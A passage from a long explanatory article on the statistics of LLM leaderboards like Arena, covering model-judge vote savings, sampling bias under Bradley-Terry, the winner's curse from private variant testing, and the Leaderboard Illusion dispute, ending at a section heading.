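V is the variance of the human votes, and E is the judge's average squared error in predicting them. If E is too close to V, the formula no longer applies and people should vote on every battle.

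Suppose the votes are balanced and the judge is right 75% of the time, so it predicts a 75% chance that people will prefer the answer it picks. Then V is 0.25 and E is 0.1875. If a human vote costs a dollar and a judge vote costs a cent, p is √(0.01 × 3), or 17%, and the plan costs about 84% as much as using human votes alone. The judge saves money only if each of its votes costs less than about 7 cents, or about 3 cents at 67% agreement. The cost of a judge vote has to include any extra answers that the models write for the judge.

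The evaluator can do better by collecting human votes more often on battles where the judge is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance of collecting a human vote should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that battle, capped at 100%. If the judge gives one answer a 90% chance of winning the human vote, its expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. At 50%, it is 0.25. The square roots are 0.3 and 0.5, so the uncertain battle should go to people about 1.7 times as often.

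In a test on Arena prompts, the method estimated GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1 with a typical error of five percentage points, using about 40% of the usual budget. But Gemini 1.5 Flash voted in place of people, and the cheap judge was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's votes. An error of five percentage points is equivalent to about 35 Arena points, more than the gap between first and tenth place in the November ranking. The method also improved estimates on a question-answering dataset with human labels, but choosing which of those items to send to people was only slightly better than picking them at random.

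### Battles that people never see

Under these rules, every battle has some chance of getting a human vote. If an evaluator instead accepts the judge's verdict whenever the judge is confident, the judge's bias no longer cancels out.

Suppose A and B are equally good, and the judge is confident in 5,000 of 10,000 battles. The judge picks A in 3,500 of these, perhaps because A's answers have more of the features it favors, while people would pick A in 2,500. People vote only on the other 5,000 battles and pick A in 2,500. A ends up with 6,000 wins, a false lead of 70 Arena points. More human votes on the uncertain battles can't reveal the error, because all of it comes from battles that only the judge decides.

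Having people vote on a random tenth of the confident battles would fix this. The judge would pick A in about 350 of those 500 battles and people would pick A in about 250, a difference of 100. Each confident battle had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, so the evaluator multiplies the difference by ten and subtracts 1,000 wins from the judge's 3,500, which gives the correct 2,500. Random checks also guard against errors in the earlier method of predicting which prompts will be decisive.

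The chance of showing a pair to people also shouldn't shrink towards zero as votes accumulate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* proves that if it does, errors in that pair's win rate can't reliably keep shrinking at the usual rate, in inverse proportion to the square root of the total number of votes. The only exception is a judge that reproduces every human vote exactly.

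### Giving both models the same luck

Another way to save votes is to reduce the randomness in the answers. A language model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so one model can win a battle by luck. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use the same random numbers for both models, so that models with the same probabilities write the same answer.

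Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad answer, and model A gives the good one 60% of the time while model B gives it 50% of the time.

| | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random numbers | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Shared random numbers | 10% | 0% | 90% |

A wins 10 percentage points more often than B whether or not the two models share random numbers. But sharing them cuts the variance of the result from 0.49 to 0.09, so measuring the difference takes less than a fifth as many battles. People also don't need to vote when the two answers are identical.

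The evaluator has to keep the ties in this case, because without them A would win 60% of the remaining battles with separate random numbers and 100% with shared ones. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models in which sharing random numbers moves one model from last place to first. This happens because they rank models by wins alone. If each tie counted as half a win, that model would come first under both methods.

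The savings are smaller with real models than this simple example suggests. On computer science questions from MMLU, comparing two small Llama models took 120 samples instead of 200 to reach the same precision, or 40% fewer. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested pairwise comparisons on 500 Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Sharing random numbers produced 11% to 24% more ties between nearly identical versions of one Llama model. It also separated the original model from a compressed version that had tied with it for first place. The researchers did not measure how many human votes the method would save.

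The method requires control over how each model samples tokens, and the models must share a vocabulary. It therefore suits a company comparing versions of its own model better than a public leaderboard with models from many companies.

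## How unequal sampling changes the scores

Most of the methods so far save votes by showing some pairs of models more often than others. If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, this affects only the precision of the scores, because the same set of scores determines the expected win rate for every pair. If it doesn't hold, how often each pair appears can change which model ranks first. Weighting the votes corrects for this, but only if every pair has some chance of appearing and the evaluator knows that chance.

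### A cycle with three possible winners

Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. A crowd can produce this cycle even if every rater with a preference is consistent. For example, a fifth of the raters could rank the models A > B > C, another fifth B > C > A and another fifth C > A > B, while the rest choose at random.

If every pair meets equally often, each model wins half its battles and all three get the same score. Suppose instead that A against B makes up 80% of 10,000 battles and the other two pairs 10% each. The scores from a Bradley-Terry fit correctly predict each model's total wins. C wins 1,000 of its 2,000 battles, so its score must be midway between the other two. A wins 4,800 of its 8,000 battles against B and 400 of its 1,000 against C. To predict this total of 5,200 wins, A's score must be about 29 points above C's and 58 above B's.

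A comes first only because most of its comparisons are with the model it beats. Raters who compare A directly with C still prefer C 60% of the time. A's lead over C would also look statistically significant, because it exceeds the margin of error of about 16 points.

Leaving out a pair has an even larger effect. If A and C never meet, the fit puts A 70 points above B and B 70 points above C. B comes first if the missing pair is A and B, and C comes first if it is B and C. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) uses this kind of example to prove that whenever one number per player can't describe all the win rates, at least two ways of choosing opponents lead to different final scores.

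The problem can arise without a cycle. Suppose that A beats B 55% of the time, both beat C 60% of the time and D 90% of the time, and C beats D 55% of the time. The models are clearly ordered A, B, C, D. But if the only battles are A against C, C against D and B against D, the fit puts B about 276 points above A, because B faces only D, which it beats 90% of the time. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proved that equal sampling avoids this error, because the fit then ranks the models by their average win rates.

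### Restoring the tie with weights

The inverse-probability weighting described earlier for prompts also works for pairs. Each pair's target share here is one third, so the evaluator weights each vote by one third divided by its pair's sampling probability.

| Pair | Battles | Wins | Weight | Weighted wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8,000 | A 4,800, B 3,200 | 0.42 | A 2,000, B 1,333 |
| B and C | 1,000 | B 600, C 400 | 3.33 | B 2,000, C 1,333 |
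| C and A | 1,000 | C 600, A 400 | 3.33 | C 2,000, A 1,333 |

Each model now has 3,333 weighted wins in 6,667 weighted battles, so the fit returns a three-way tie.

To use these weights, the evaluator has to record the pair's sampling probability at the moment of each choice. If the probability depends on the prompt or the rater, the record has to include that too.

As with prompts, weighting makes the result noisier. In this example, measuring the gap between A and C takes nearly three times as many votes as it would with equal sampling. If A and C had only a 0.1% chance of being paired, about ten votes would have to count as 3,333.

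If Bradley-Terry did hold, weighted and unweighted fits would estimate the same scores, but with these battle shares the weighted fit would need about 2.4 times as many votes to measure the gap between A and B as precisely.

### The sandwich variance

The usual formula for a score's variance is one divided by the information in the votes. It assumes that Bradley-Terry is right and treats a vote with a weight of 333 as 333 separate votes. The "sandwich" formula drops both assumptions. For a single score it is

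variance = (1/H) × J × (1/H).

H measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the score moves away from its best value. J measures how much the votes' pulls on the score actually vary, using the squared weights. The formula is called a sandwich because J sits between two copies of 1/H. If the model is right and every weight is 1, J equals H in large samples and the formula reduces to the usual 1/H.

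For the weighted votes in the table, the margin for the gap between A and C is about ±10 points with the usual formula and ±16 with the sandwich formula.

Chiang and colleagues chose sandwich intervals for Arena in 2024, partly because these were narrower in large samples than intervals from repeatedly resampling the votes. But the sandwich formula doesn't correct for an uneven mix of battles. It gives a sound interval around A's 29-point lead in the unweighted votes, even though that lead would disappear under equal sampling.

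Chiang and colleagues' guarantee for the win rates has two main conditions. Every pair's sampling probability must stay above some positive minimum, because a pair with no chance of selection would need an infinite weight. The probabilities must also stabilize in the long run, which is difficult on a site that keeps adding and retiring models.

Hamilton and colleagues show that the fit has a single answer under a weaker condition, which is that the battles link all the models, directly or through others. But that answer can still be misleading, as in the examples with a missing pair.

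### Why adaptive averages are biased

Sampling that reacts to earlier votes also biases the win rate of a single pair. Suppose a model wins 50% of its battles in the long run and the evaluator runs two rounds. The model always appears in the first round. If it wins, it also appears in the second, but if it loses, it has only a 25% chance of appearing again.

| First round | Second round | Chance | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
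|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Not shown | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Loss | Loss | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| Loss | Win | 6.25% | 50% | 200% |
| Win | Loss | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Win | Win | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all cases | | | 40.6% | 50% |

The plain average is too low because a lucky model gets another battle, which may lower its record, while an unlucky model often doesn't get another battle that could raise it.

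The weighted estimate, which Chiang and colleagues use for win rates, divides each win by the model's chance of appearing in that round and then averages over both rounds. It is right on average but too noisy to be useful with only two rounds. One of the five outcomes gives an impossible win rate of 200%.

The bias persists in longer tests. Suppose a model with a true win rate of 50% gets 100 votes. The evaluator drops it if it wins fewer than 50 and otherwise collects 900 more votes. The model's observed win rate then averages 48.2%, which lowers its score by about 12 Elo points. Weighting the votes can't correct this bias, because a dropped model can't be sampled again. If the evaluator waits for 5,000 votes before making one such decision, the average bias is at most about 2 Elo points.

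### Testing Arena's claim

The published details support a narrower claim than Arena's statement that reweighting the votes in the fit keeps its scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set".

According to its changelog, Arena introduced its current method, an "improved reweighting scheme", on 23 July 2025. The scheme weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. Arena warns that this widens the confidence intervals and produces more ties. LMArena included reweighting in Arena-Rank, the package behind its leaderboards.

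Weighting battles by how often each pair of models appears is different from weighting them by the recorded probability of choosing that pair, which Chiang and colleagues described in 2024. The published Arena-Rank example gives the package only the names of the two models and the winner of each battle. From these, the package can calculate how often a pair appeared but not how likely Arena was to choose it at the time.

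If the probabilities are fixed and every pair appears many times, this difference hardly matters. Weighting each pair by one over its number of battles would restore the tie in the three-model cycle. But if sampling reacts to the votes, these weights don't remove the bias, because they give every vote on a pair the same weight and so don't change the pair's average. Arena's sampling reacts to the votes because Arena shows leading models more often and considers overall scores when retiring models. The resulting bias is probably small for models with thousands of votes, but it could still reorder models that are only a point apart.

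Weighting the votes can't correct for retired models, because a model that joins the site after another has left is never compared with it, so there are no votes to weight. Arena still counts old battles against models that are no longer on the leaderboard, which makes the scores more precise. But the fit can give equal weight only to pairs that have been compared, and that set changes as models come and go. If Bradley-Terry doesn't hold, a model's score can therefore change depending on which opponents were available while it was on the site.

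The same weights also don't adjust for changes in the prompts or the voters. Suppose that A and B are equally good, and each beats C on 65% of coding prompts and 45% of other prompts. A meets C when 20% of prompts are about code, and wins 49% of the time. B meets C later, when 30% are about code, and wins 51% of the time. Even with equal weight on the two pairs, the fit puts B about 14 points above A, which is more than half the span of the November top ten.

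Arena's prompts shifted towards coding in May 2026, and the bias corrections it added then don't adjust for the new mix of prompts. If older and newer models received their votes at different times, only weights or statistical models that account for prompts and voters could make their results comparable.

If Arena shows one company's models less often than another's, weighting can remove the resulting bias, but the scores for those models will still be less precise.

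### How badly Bradley-Terry fits real votes

These problems matter only to the extent that real votes depart from Bradley-Terry. Tang and colleagues tested this on 1,493,621 Arena battles among 129 models by checking whether extra information about the two models improved predictions of the winner, which it shouldn't if Bradley-Terry is right. Their standard test didn't reject Bradley-Terry. A version that used different extra information rejected it with a p-value of 0.001, meaning that an improvement that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand tests.

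The departure from the Bradley-Terry assumption seems to be small. Tang and colleagues also compared how well rating methods predicted the next vote, using average log loss, which is 0.693 for a coin toss and lower for better predictions. Ordinary Elo ratings scored 0.6607, a method that can represent cycles scored 0.6611, and one with a separate win rate for each pair scored 0.6619. The more flexible methods have many more numbers to estimate, so noise probably cancels out what they gain by dropping the assumption. One score per model is therefore a good summary for predicting votes, but small prediction errors could still change the order of models a few points apart.

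Changes in voters or prompts over time could also cause a poor fit, so a poor fit doesn't prove that preferences form cycles. Some of the cycles that earlier studies counted in Arena votes may be due to chance, so those counts don't prove it either. If three models are equally good, their observed results form a cycle a quarter of the time, so ten such models should show about 30 apparent cycles among their 120 groups of three.

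Other research suggests that cycles are common, but under conditions unlike Arena's. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) studies randomly generated preferences, and in one calculation any three given options form a cycle with probability 1/18. At that rate, 427 models would almost certainly include at least one cycle, but real models differ in quality and raters don't rank them at random.

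*Beyond Arrow* (2026) instead treats measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters, three at a time. It found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects on the MMLU exam, but it searched many combinations of models and measures and counted a subject if any one of them produced a cycle. This is better evidence that measures such as accuracy and speed can conflict than that human preferences form cycles.

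#### Differences between raters

The choice of raters can also change the size of a lead. The table shows how often Arena's users and two experts from Chiang and colleagues' study preferred GPT-4-Turbo in the same battles, and the equivalent lead in Arena points.

| Opponent | Arena users | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 81.2% (254 points) | 89.4% (370) | 86.9% (329) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% (203 points) | 82.5% (269) | 89.4% (370) |

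The experts saw larger leads than the users did, but they also differed from each other by about 100 points on the second pair. Everyone preferred GPT-4-Turbo, so we can't tell from these older results whether experts and users would choose different winners among today's closely matched models. The results still show that weighting the pairs correctly isn't enough if the raters differ from the people the score should represent.

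### Scores that don't assume Bradley-Terry

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, avoid the dependence on sampling by defining the scores before looking at which battles took place. Their method, DMLRank, starts from the win rate of every pair on every kind of prompt. The evaluator then chooses how to turn these win rates into scores. Besides the Borda score, the options include:

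- The Bradley-Terry projection finds the scores that come closest to the log odds of all the pairs, with every pair counted equally.
- Rank centrality imagines a user who keeps switching between models according to raters' preferences. A model's score is the share of time the user spends on it.

All three give a tie in the three-model cycle, whatever the sampling probabilities.

Most pairs never meet on most prompts, so DMLRank has to estimate the missing win rates. It then corrects its predictions with real votes, much as the earlier methods corrected model judges:

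1. A machine-learning model predicts the vote for every pair on every prompt. It can use a model judge's verdict as one of its inputs.
2. The method calculates scores from these predictions.
3. Wherever a real vote exists, it subtracts the prediction from the vote, divides by the sampling probability and multiplies by that pair's influence on the score.
4. It adds the average of these corrections to the scores.

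Suppose the predicted win rate is 70%, the true rate is 60% and the pair has a 25% chance of appearing. A win contributes (1 − 0.7)/0.25 = 1.2, a loss contributes (0 − 0.7)/0.25 = −2.8, and a prompt without a vote contributes 0. The average correction is −0.1, which lowers the estimate to 60%. The method never uses a vote to train the model that predicts it, because doing so could make the prediction errors look too small.

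In simulations with 1,000 samples, the corrected 95% intervals for Borda scores contained the true score 94% of the time, compared with 17% for intervals based on predictions alone. The corrected intervals for Bradley-Terry scores contained the true score 85% to 90% of the time. Another version of the method relies on the Bradley-Terry model being correct. It was more accurate when the model held exactly, but lost this advantage when the model didn't hold.

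Frauen and colleagues also applied DMLRank to 32,980 Arena prompts and 20 models. The rankings largely agreed with an earlier published ranking, though the Bradley-Terry version differed from it more than the other two did. There was no true ranking to compare them with. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) uses a related correction but keeps the Bradley-Terry model and lets scores vary by prompt.

#### Which votes to collect

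DMLRank includes a rule for dividing a vote budget. It sets each pair's sampling probability in proportion to

√(influence² × variance of the vote / cost of the vote),

with a minimum that keeps every pair in play. If a vote costs four times as much, the pair appears half as often.

How often each pair should be shown depends on the score. For Borda scores, every pair has the same influence, so an evenly matched pair should appear about 1.7 times as often as a 90-10 pair. For the Bradley-Terry projection, the formula implies that the 90-10 pair should appear 1.7 times as often as the even one. This is because an error of one percentage point in the win rate changes the estimated gap by about 19 rating points when the win rate is 90%, but by only 7 when it is 50%.

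The earlier advice to match models of similar strength assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which lets the evaluator infer the gap between two models of very different strength from other battles. Without that assumption, the evaluator has to collect votes on such pairs directly.

Frauen and colleagues compared their sampling rule with random sampling in 50 simulated runs, with a budget of 2,000 votes. Their rule reduced the mean squared error by 8% for Borda scores, 4% for Bradley-Terry scores and 15% for rank centrality. The confidence intervals overlapped in all three cases, so the gains could be due to chance. So far, the case for using DMLRank to analyze votes is stronger than the case for using it to reduce the number of votes needed.

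DMLRank also becomes unstable when some pairs have very small sampling probabilities. And it assumes that, for a given prompt, whether a vote is missing doesn't depend on what the vote would have been. If visitors who dislike one model's answers tend to leave without voting, the correction can't recover their preferences.

### The social-choice objection

Even with perfect weights, someone still has to decide what the ranking should represent. Frauen and colleagues use social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, to argue that no single ranking method is best by every standard.

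Like the Borda score, a Bradley-Terry ranking depends on which models are in the pool. Suppose a company adds D, an exact copy of C, to the three-model cycle. B beats both copies, and A loses to both. If every pair is sampled equally, B now leads C and D by about 17 points and A by 35, even though the win rates between the original models haven't changed.

Another objection is that a single ranking can hide a minority's preferences. The *Pluralistic Leaderboards Explorer*, a website about a 2026 proposal from Ariel Procaccia's group at Harvard, gives the example of 30% of users who strongly prefer model X for coding and 70% who prefer model Y for everything else. According to the site, Bradley-Terry ranks Y first and ignores the minority. The proposal gives groups of voters influence in proportion to their size.

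The site overstates the problem, because the minority's votes count too. If the majority chooses Y in 60% of battles and the minority chooses X in 90%, X wins 55% of all votes and comes first, so the ranking misleads the majority rather than the minority. A single list can't show both groups which model suits them, but category leaderboards could.

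## Private testing and publishing only the best result

A company that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score will, on average, publish a score that is too high. This happens even if every vote is honest and the evaluator weights the votes to correct for unequal sampling, because the top score partly reflects luck. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. In 2025 it was at the center of a public dispute between Arena and a group of researchers over private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model that Arena tests under anonymous labels.

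### The winner's curse

Suppose a company tests two identical variants with a true score of 1500 and publishes only the better result. Each test independently gives either 1490 or 1510 with equal probability. The better result is 1490 only if both tests give 1490, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 1510. The published score is therefore 1505 on average, although neither test was biased.

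The more variants a lab tests, the more luck tends to inflate the best score. If 20 identical variants have independent, normally distributed errors, the best score is on average 1.87 standard errors too high. A 95% margin of error of ±27 points means a standard error of 13.8 points, so the best score is on average about 26 points too high. With a margin of ±5 points, it is about 5 points too high.

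| Identical variants tested | Inflation with ±27 | Inflation with ±10 | Inflation with ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 26 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 | 31 | 11 | 6 |

Confidence intervals give little protection against this selection effect. A single 95% interval lies entirely above the true score 2.5% of the time. If a company tests 20 identical variants and publishes only the best result, the published interval lies entirely above the true score about 40% of the time.

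The bias comes from using the same votes to choose the best variant and to report its score. Choosing the variant that did best isn't a mistake in itself. An error that shifts all the variants' scores together, such as one caused by a week of unusual prompts, doesn't add to the inflation, because it doesn't help one variant beat another.

### The audit of Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated whether Arena's practices gave some companies this advantage. They combined several sources covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena. They disclose this and write that they began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to get too few battles.

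Arena removes private variants from the data it publishes, so the researchers collected 5,864 battles from the site themselves between January and March 2025. They asked each pair of models who they were and who had trained them. Arena doesn't count such battles, and the researchers always voted for a tie as a further precaution.

The researchers attributed 64 private models to ten providers and could not attribute another 14. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, while Google had ten and Amazon had seven. Meta had 16 more on the image leaderboard. The researchers found none from academic labs.

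The counts are approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. For several of Arena's own experimental systems, the answer was OpenAI or Google. But LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* doesn't dispute the figure for Meta.

The two sides disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy for a few preferred providers. LMArena says that it published its rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and that any provider can submit as many variants as the site has room for. It adds that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It does not compare Cohere's total with Meta's or Google's.

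Each side is partly right about the facts. Private testing was public knowledge, but LMArena promised in its reply that a future policy will "explicitly state" that providers may test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear. The researchers inferred which companies knew about private testing from which companies did it, but smaller labs may have done less of it because they had fewer versions to test.

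Neither side disputes that Arena publishes scores only for models that the public can use, so the scores of rejected variants stay private. This is the most important fact for the winner's curse. Private tests are common. LMArena's *two year celebration* reported more than 300 of them, alongside more than 400 public models.

### A live test with identical models

To see what a developer could gain from private testing, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B in March 2025 without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, each with a margin of error of roughly 21 points. Four other models scored between them.

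LMArena gives the results as 1069 (±27) and 1054 (about ±20). It notes that these intervals overlap and correctly concludes that the difference is ordinary noise. With the margins in the paper, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about 27% of the time.

But the overlap doesn't answer the criticism, because nobody claimed that one copy was better. Ordinary noise produces the winner's curse. A company that published only the higher score would gain about 8 points over the average of the two. Over many such experiments, the gain would average about 6 points.

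The company also replied that there was no evidence the copies would rank differently. The copies did have different positions when sorted by score, but Arena's official rank at the time accounted for confidence intervals, so models with similar scores could share a rank.

A second test used two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that Cohere considered equally good candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margin of error for this 38-point difference is about 34 points, so at least part of the difference was probably real.

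### How much many variants can gain

The two sides gave very different figures for larger numbers of variants. An early version of the paper included a graph that showed a gain of 100 points or more. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the graph simply used scores drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 1200. A wider curve produces a larger gain.

The current version of the paper describes a simulation with battles and a Bradley-Terry fit, and estimates a gain of about 50 points from 20 differing variants. Its summary of findings still gives about 100 points for ten variants, which is inconsistent with the new result.

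For identical variants, the two estimates are much closer. Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points from 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. LMArena's simulation, which started from real Arena data, gave about 11 points. Much of the difference arises because Singh and colleagues use √(2 ln N) standard errors as the gain from the best of N variants, which is too high for ordinary values of N. For 50 variants, this formula gives 2.80 standard errors, while the true average is 2.25. With a standard error of 6.3 points, the correct gain is about 14 points. Ties could explain most of the remaining difference, because they make scores less variable. If a third of the votes were ties, the gain would be about 12 points.

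The effect, which LMArena calls minimal, matters more when models have close scores. In the November 2026 ranking, an extra 11 points would have lifted Claude Opus 5.5 from fifth place to third. The 11-point estimate assumes 3,000 votes per variant, but Arena now requires only 1,000. With a third as many votes, the gain is √3 times as large, or about 19 points.

### Luck and real differences

The remaining disagreement is about variants that differ in their true scores. Suppose a company tests 20 variants with 1,000 votes each, so every measured score has a standard error of about 11 points. The best score will exceed the average partly because that variant is better and partly because it was lucky. The table shows how much each contributes for different spreads of true scores.

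| Standard deviation of the true scores | Average lead of the best score | Real advantage | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 21 points | 0 points | 21 points |
| 5 | 23 | 4 | 19 |
| 10 | 28 | 13 | 15 |
| 20 | 43 | 33 | 10 |

Fresh votes remove only the effect in the last column. Singh and colleagues combine the two effects and conclude that selection bias never vanishes when variants differ, however many votes they get. *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that this confuses luck with choosing a better model, which a benchmark is supposed to help with. The note is right about the statistics, because if a variant truly scores 33 points above the others with Arena's voters, reporting that score isn't an error.

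In the paper's strongest example of unfairness, a simulation, a weaker family of models outranks a stronger one because its maker can test many variants while the rival submits only one. If the variants differ enough, the chosen one may really be better than the rival's model. The rival's complaint is then that it didn't get the same chance to choose, rather than that the score is wrong.

The share of a typical gain that is luck depends on how much real variants differ, and neither side measured that. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points across the variants. The gap between the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B is consistent with that, but one pair can't show what is typical. Arena could settle the question by publishing the scores of past private variants, even without their makers' names.

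A real advantage on Arena may still be of little use elsewhere. The voters may like longer answers, a friendlier tone or more formatting, and a company can find the variant that best suits those tastes. Another thousand votes from the same people would reflect the same tastes and so confirm the advantage.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In the clearest case of tuning, in April 2025, Meta promoted its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, with the Arena score of a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers".

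Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, promised to change its rules and added the downloadable version. When the downloadable version's score appeared a few days later, it ranked 32nd, whereas the experimental version had entered the leaderboard in second place.

A gap that large can't be luck, so the winner's curse explains little of the episode. Arena's voters preferred the experimental version. Its score misled readers because it was for a model they couldn't get. More votes on the experimental version would only have made that score more precise, while testing the released model exposed the problem at once.

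### Battles, data and retired models

Singh and colleagues also found that providers got very different numbers of battles. A single model's share of a day's battles peaked at 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI and 18% for Meta, but 3.4% for the Allen Institute for AI and 3.3% for Reka.

These figures are also subject to the winner's curse, because each is the highest of several noisy daily counts. OpenAI's 34% comes from 34 of 100 battles on one day, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points. Google had about 25 models in the sample and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances of an unusually high count. Still, chance can't explain why a single Google variant appeared in 52 of 152 battles.

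LMArena doesn't deny the differences, and says that giving leading models extra battles is better for visitors. It also gives new models extra battles, which partly explains the pattern, since new models from Microsoft and Nvidia reached about 13%. But being new doesn't explain why a model from the Allen Institute got only 5 of 151 battles. The disagreement is mostly about whether a better experience for visitors justifies unequal sampling.

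More battles also give a company more data. Providers that run their own models see every prompt Arena sends them, while those whose models run on someone else's service could request only 20% of the data. The researchers estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

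LMArena objected that open models had 40.9% of the battles, not 8.8%. The figures differ almost entirely because they use different definitions of "open". The paper's current figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models, which people can download but under more restrictive licenses, brings the total to 38.6%.

#### What the data are worth

To test whether training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They used GPT-4o to judge each version against Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, and also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

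| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the exam score fell slightly. LMArena replied that a fixed set of prompts with a model judge isn't the same as Arena. Singh and colleagues point out that rankings on this test have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a test whose rankings of ordinary models match people's can still overrate a model trained on similar prompts. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can raise a model's win rate with this judge, but the size of the gain with human voters is unknown.

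Some benefit with human voters is plausible because some prompts recur. About 7% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns more broadly that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard.

#### Models that disappear

The last complaint is that Arena retired models without notice. It officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models were averaging ten or fewer battles over seven weeks in spring 2025. This affected 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models. Because these rates are similar, the missing notices were a bigger problem than the difference between the groups. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly and now keeps a public list.

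The researchers also simulated four models and retired one just as the mix of prompts changed, which altered the order of the others. The win rates were extreme, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first kind of prompt but only 20% on the second. The simulation shows that retiring a model can distort a ranking, but it doesn't establish whether or how much retirements have changed Arena's scores.

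### The rules for unreleased models

Arena's rules of 30 April 2026 address parts of the criticism. If Arena tested a model anonymously before its release, it marks the score as preliminary until the public version has received "enough fresh votes", but it doesn't specify how many are enough. In 2025 LMArena had promised to mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes arrived, but only for companies that tested more than ten variants at once.

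It also doesn't specify whether the final score includes the votes from before the release. If it does, new votes reduce the effect of lucky early votes but don't remove it. The table tracks the highest-scoring of 20 identical variants, which the company chose after each had received 1,000 votes.

| Fresh votes | Inflation if old votes count | Margin if old votes count | Margin with fresh votes only |
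|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 points | ±22 | – |
| 1,000 | 10 | ±15 | ±22 |
| 2,000 | 7 | ±12 | ±15 |
| 4,000 | 4 | ±10 | ±11 |
| 9,000 | 2 | ±7 | ±7 |

LMArena's argument that the bias quickly disappears is fair for a model that stays on the site for months, but weaker for the first weeks after a launch, when the score gets the most attention. Discarding the old votes removes the bias at once, and barely reduces precision once the model has a few thousand new votes. Arena made such a change in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four specialized leaderboards from votes cast on or after 1 July, without giving a reason in its changelog.

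#### Withdrawing a variant

A company can withdraw an unreleased model at any time before the test ends. Arena shares the results only after it has collected enough votes, which should make it harder to quit because of a bad early score. But a company can still benefit from the winner's curse by finishing every test and releasing only the variant that did best, because Arena will never list the unreleased ones.

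Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time. The limit alone would help only a little. The highest score among three identical variants with 1,000 votes each would still be about 9 points too high, and a provider could test nine groups of three in a row. Arena has set no fixed limit and allows multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints". It doesn't require providers to disclose how many they tested.

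#### Battles between public models

At least 20% of battles must be between two public models. This limits private testing, but up to 80% of battles could still involve an unreleased model. If Arena leaves those battles out of the public scores, it could need up to five times as many battles in total to score the public models with the same precision. The rule does not affect the winner's curse, because it does not limit how many variants a developer can test or which one it can publish.

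#### Releasing the same model

Another rule responds to problems like the one with Maverick. A company can put a model on the leaderboard up to two weeks before its general release if visitors can already use it on Arena, but the company must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the score if it finds a difference, but doesn't explain how it would check. Arena also shares conversations from private tests with the companies "to help them improve their models", which still helps companies tune models to Arena's voters.

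Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* is an undated version of the policy. It also covers Arena's agent mode, so it is probably newer. It keeps the rules on preliminary scores, withdrawal and the 20% minimum. It requires public access to be global, and it no longer mentions extra battles for new and leading models as an example of how sampling may vary.

### Arena's paying customers

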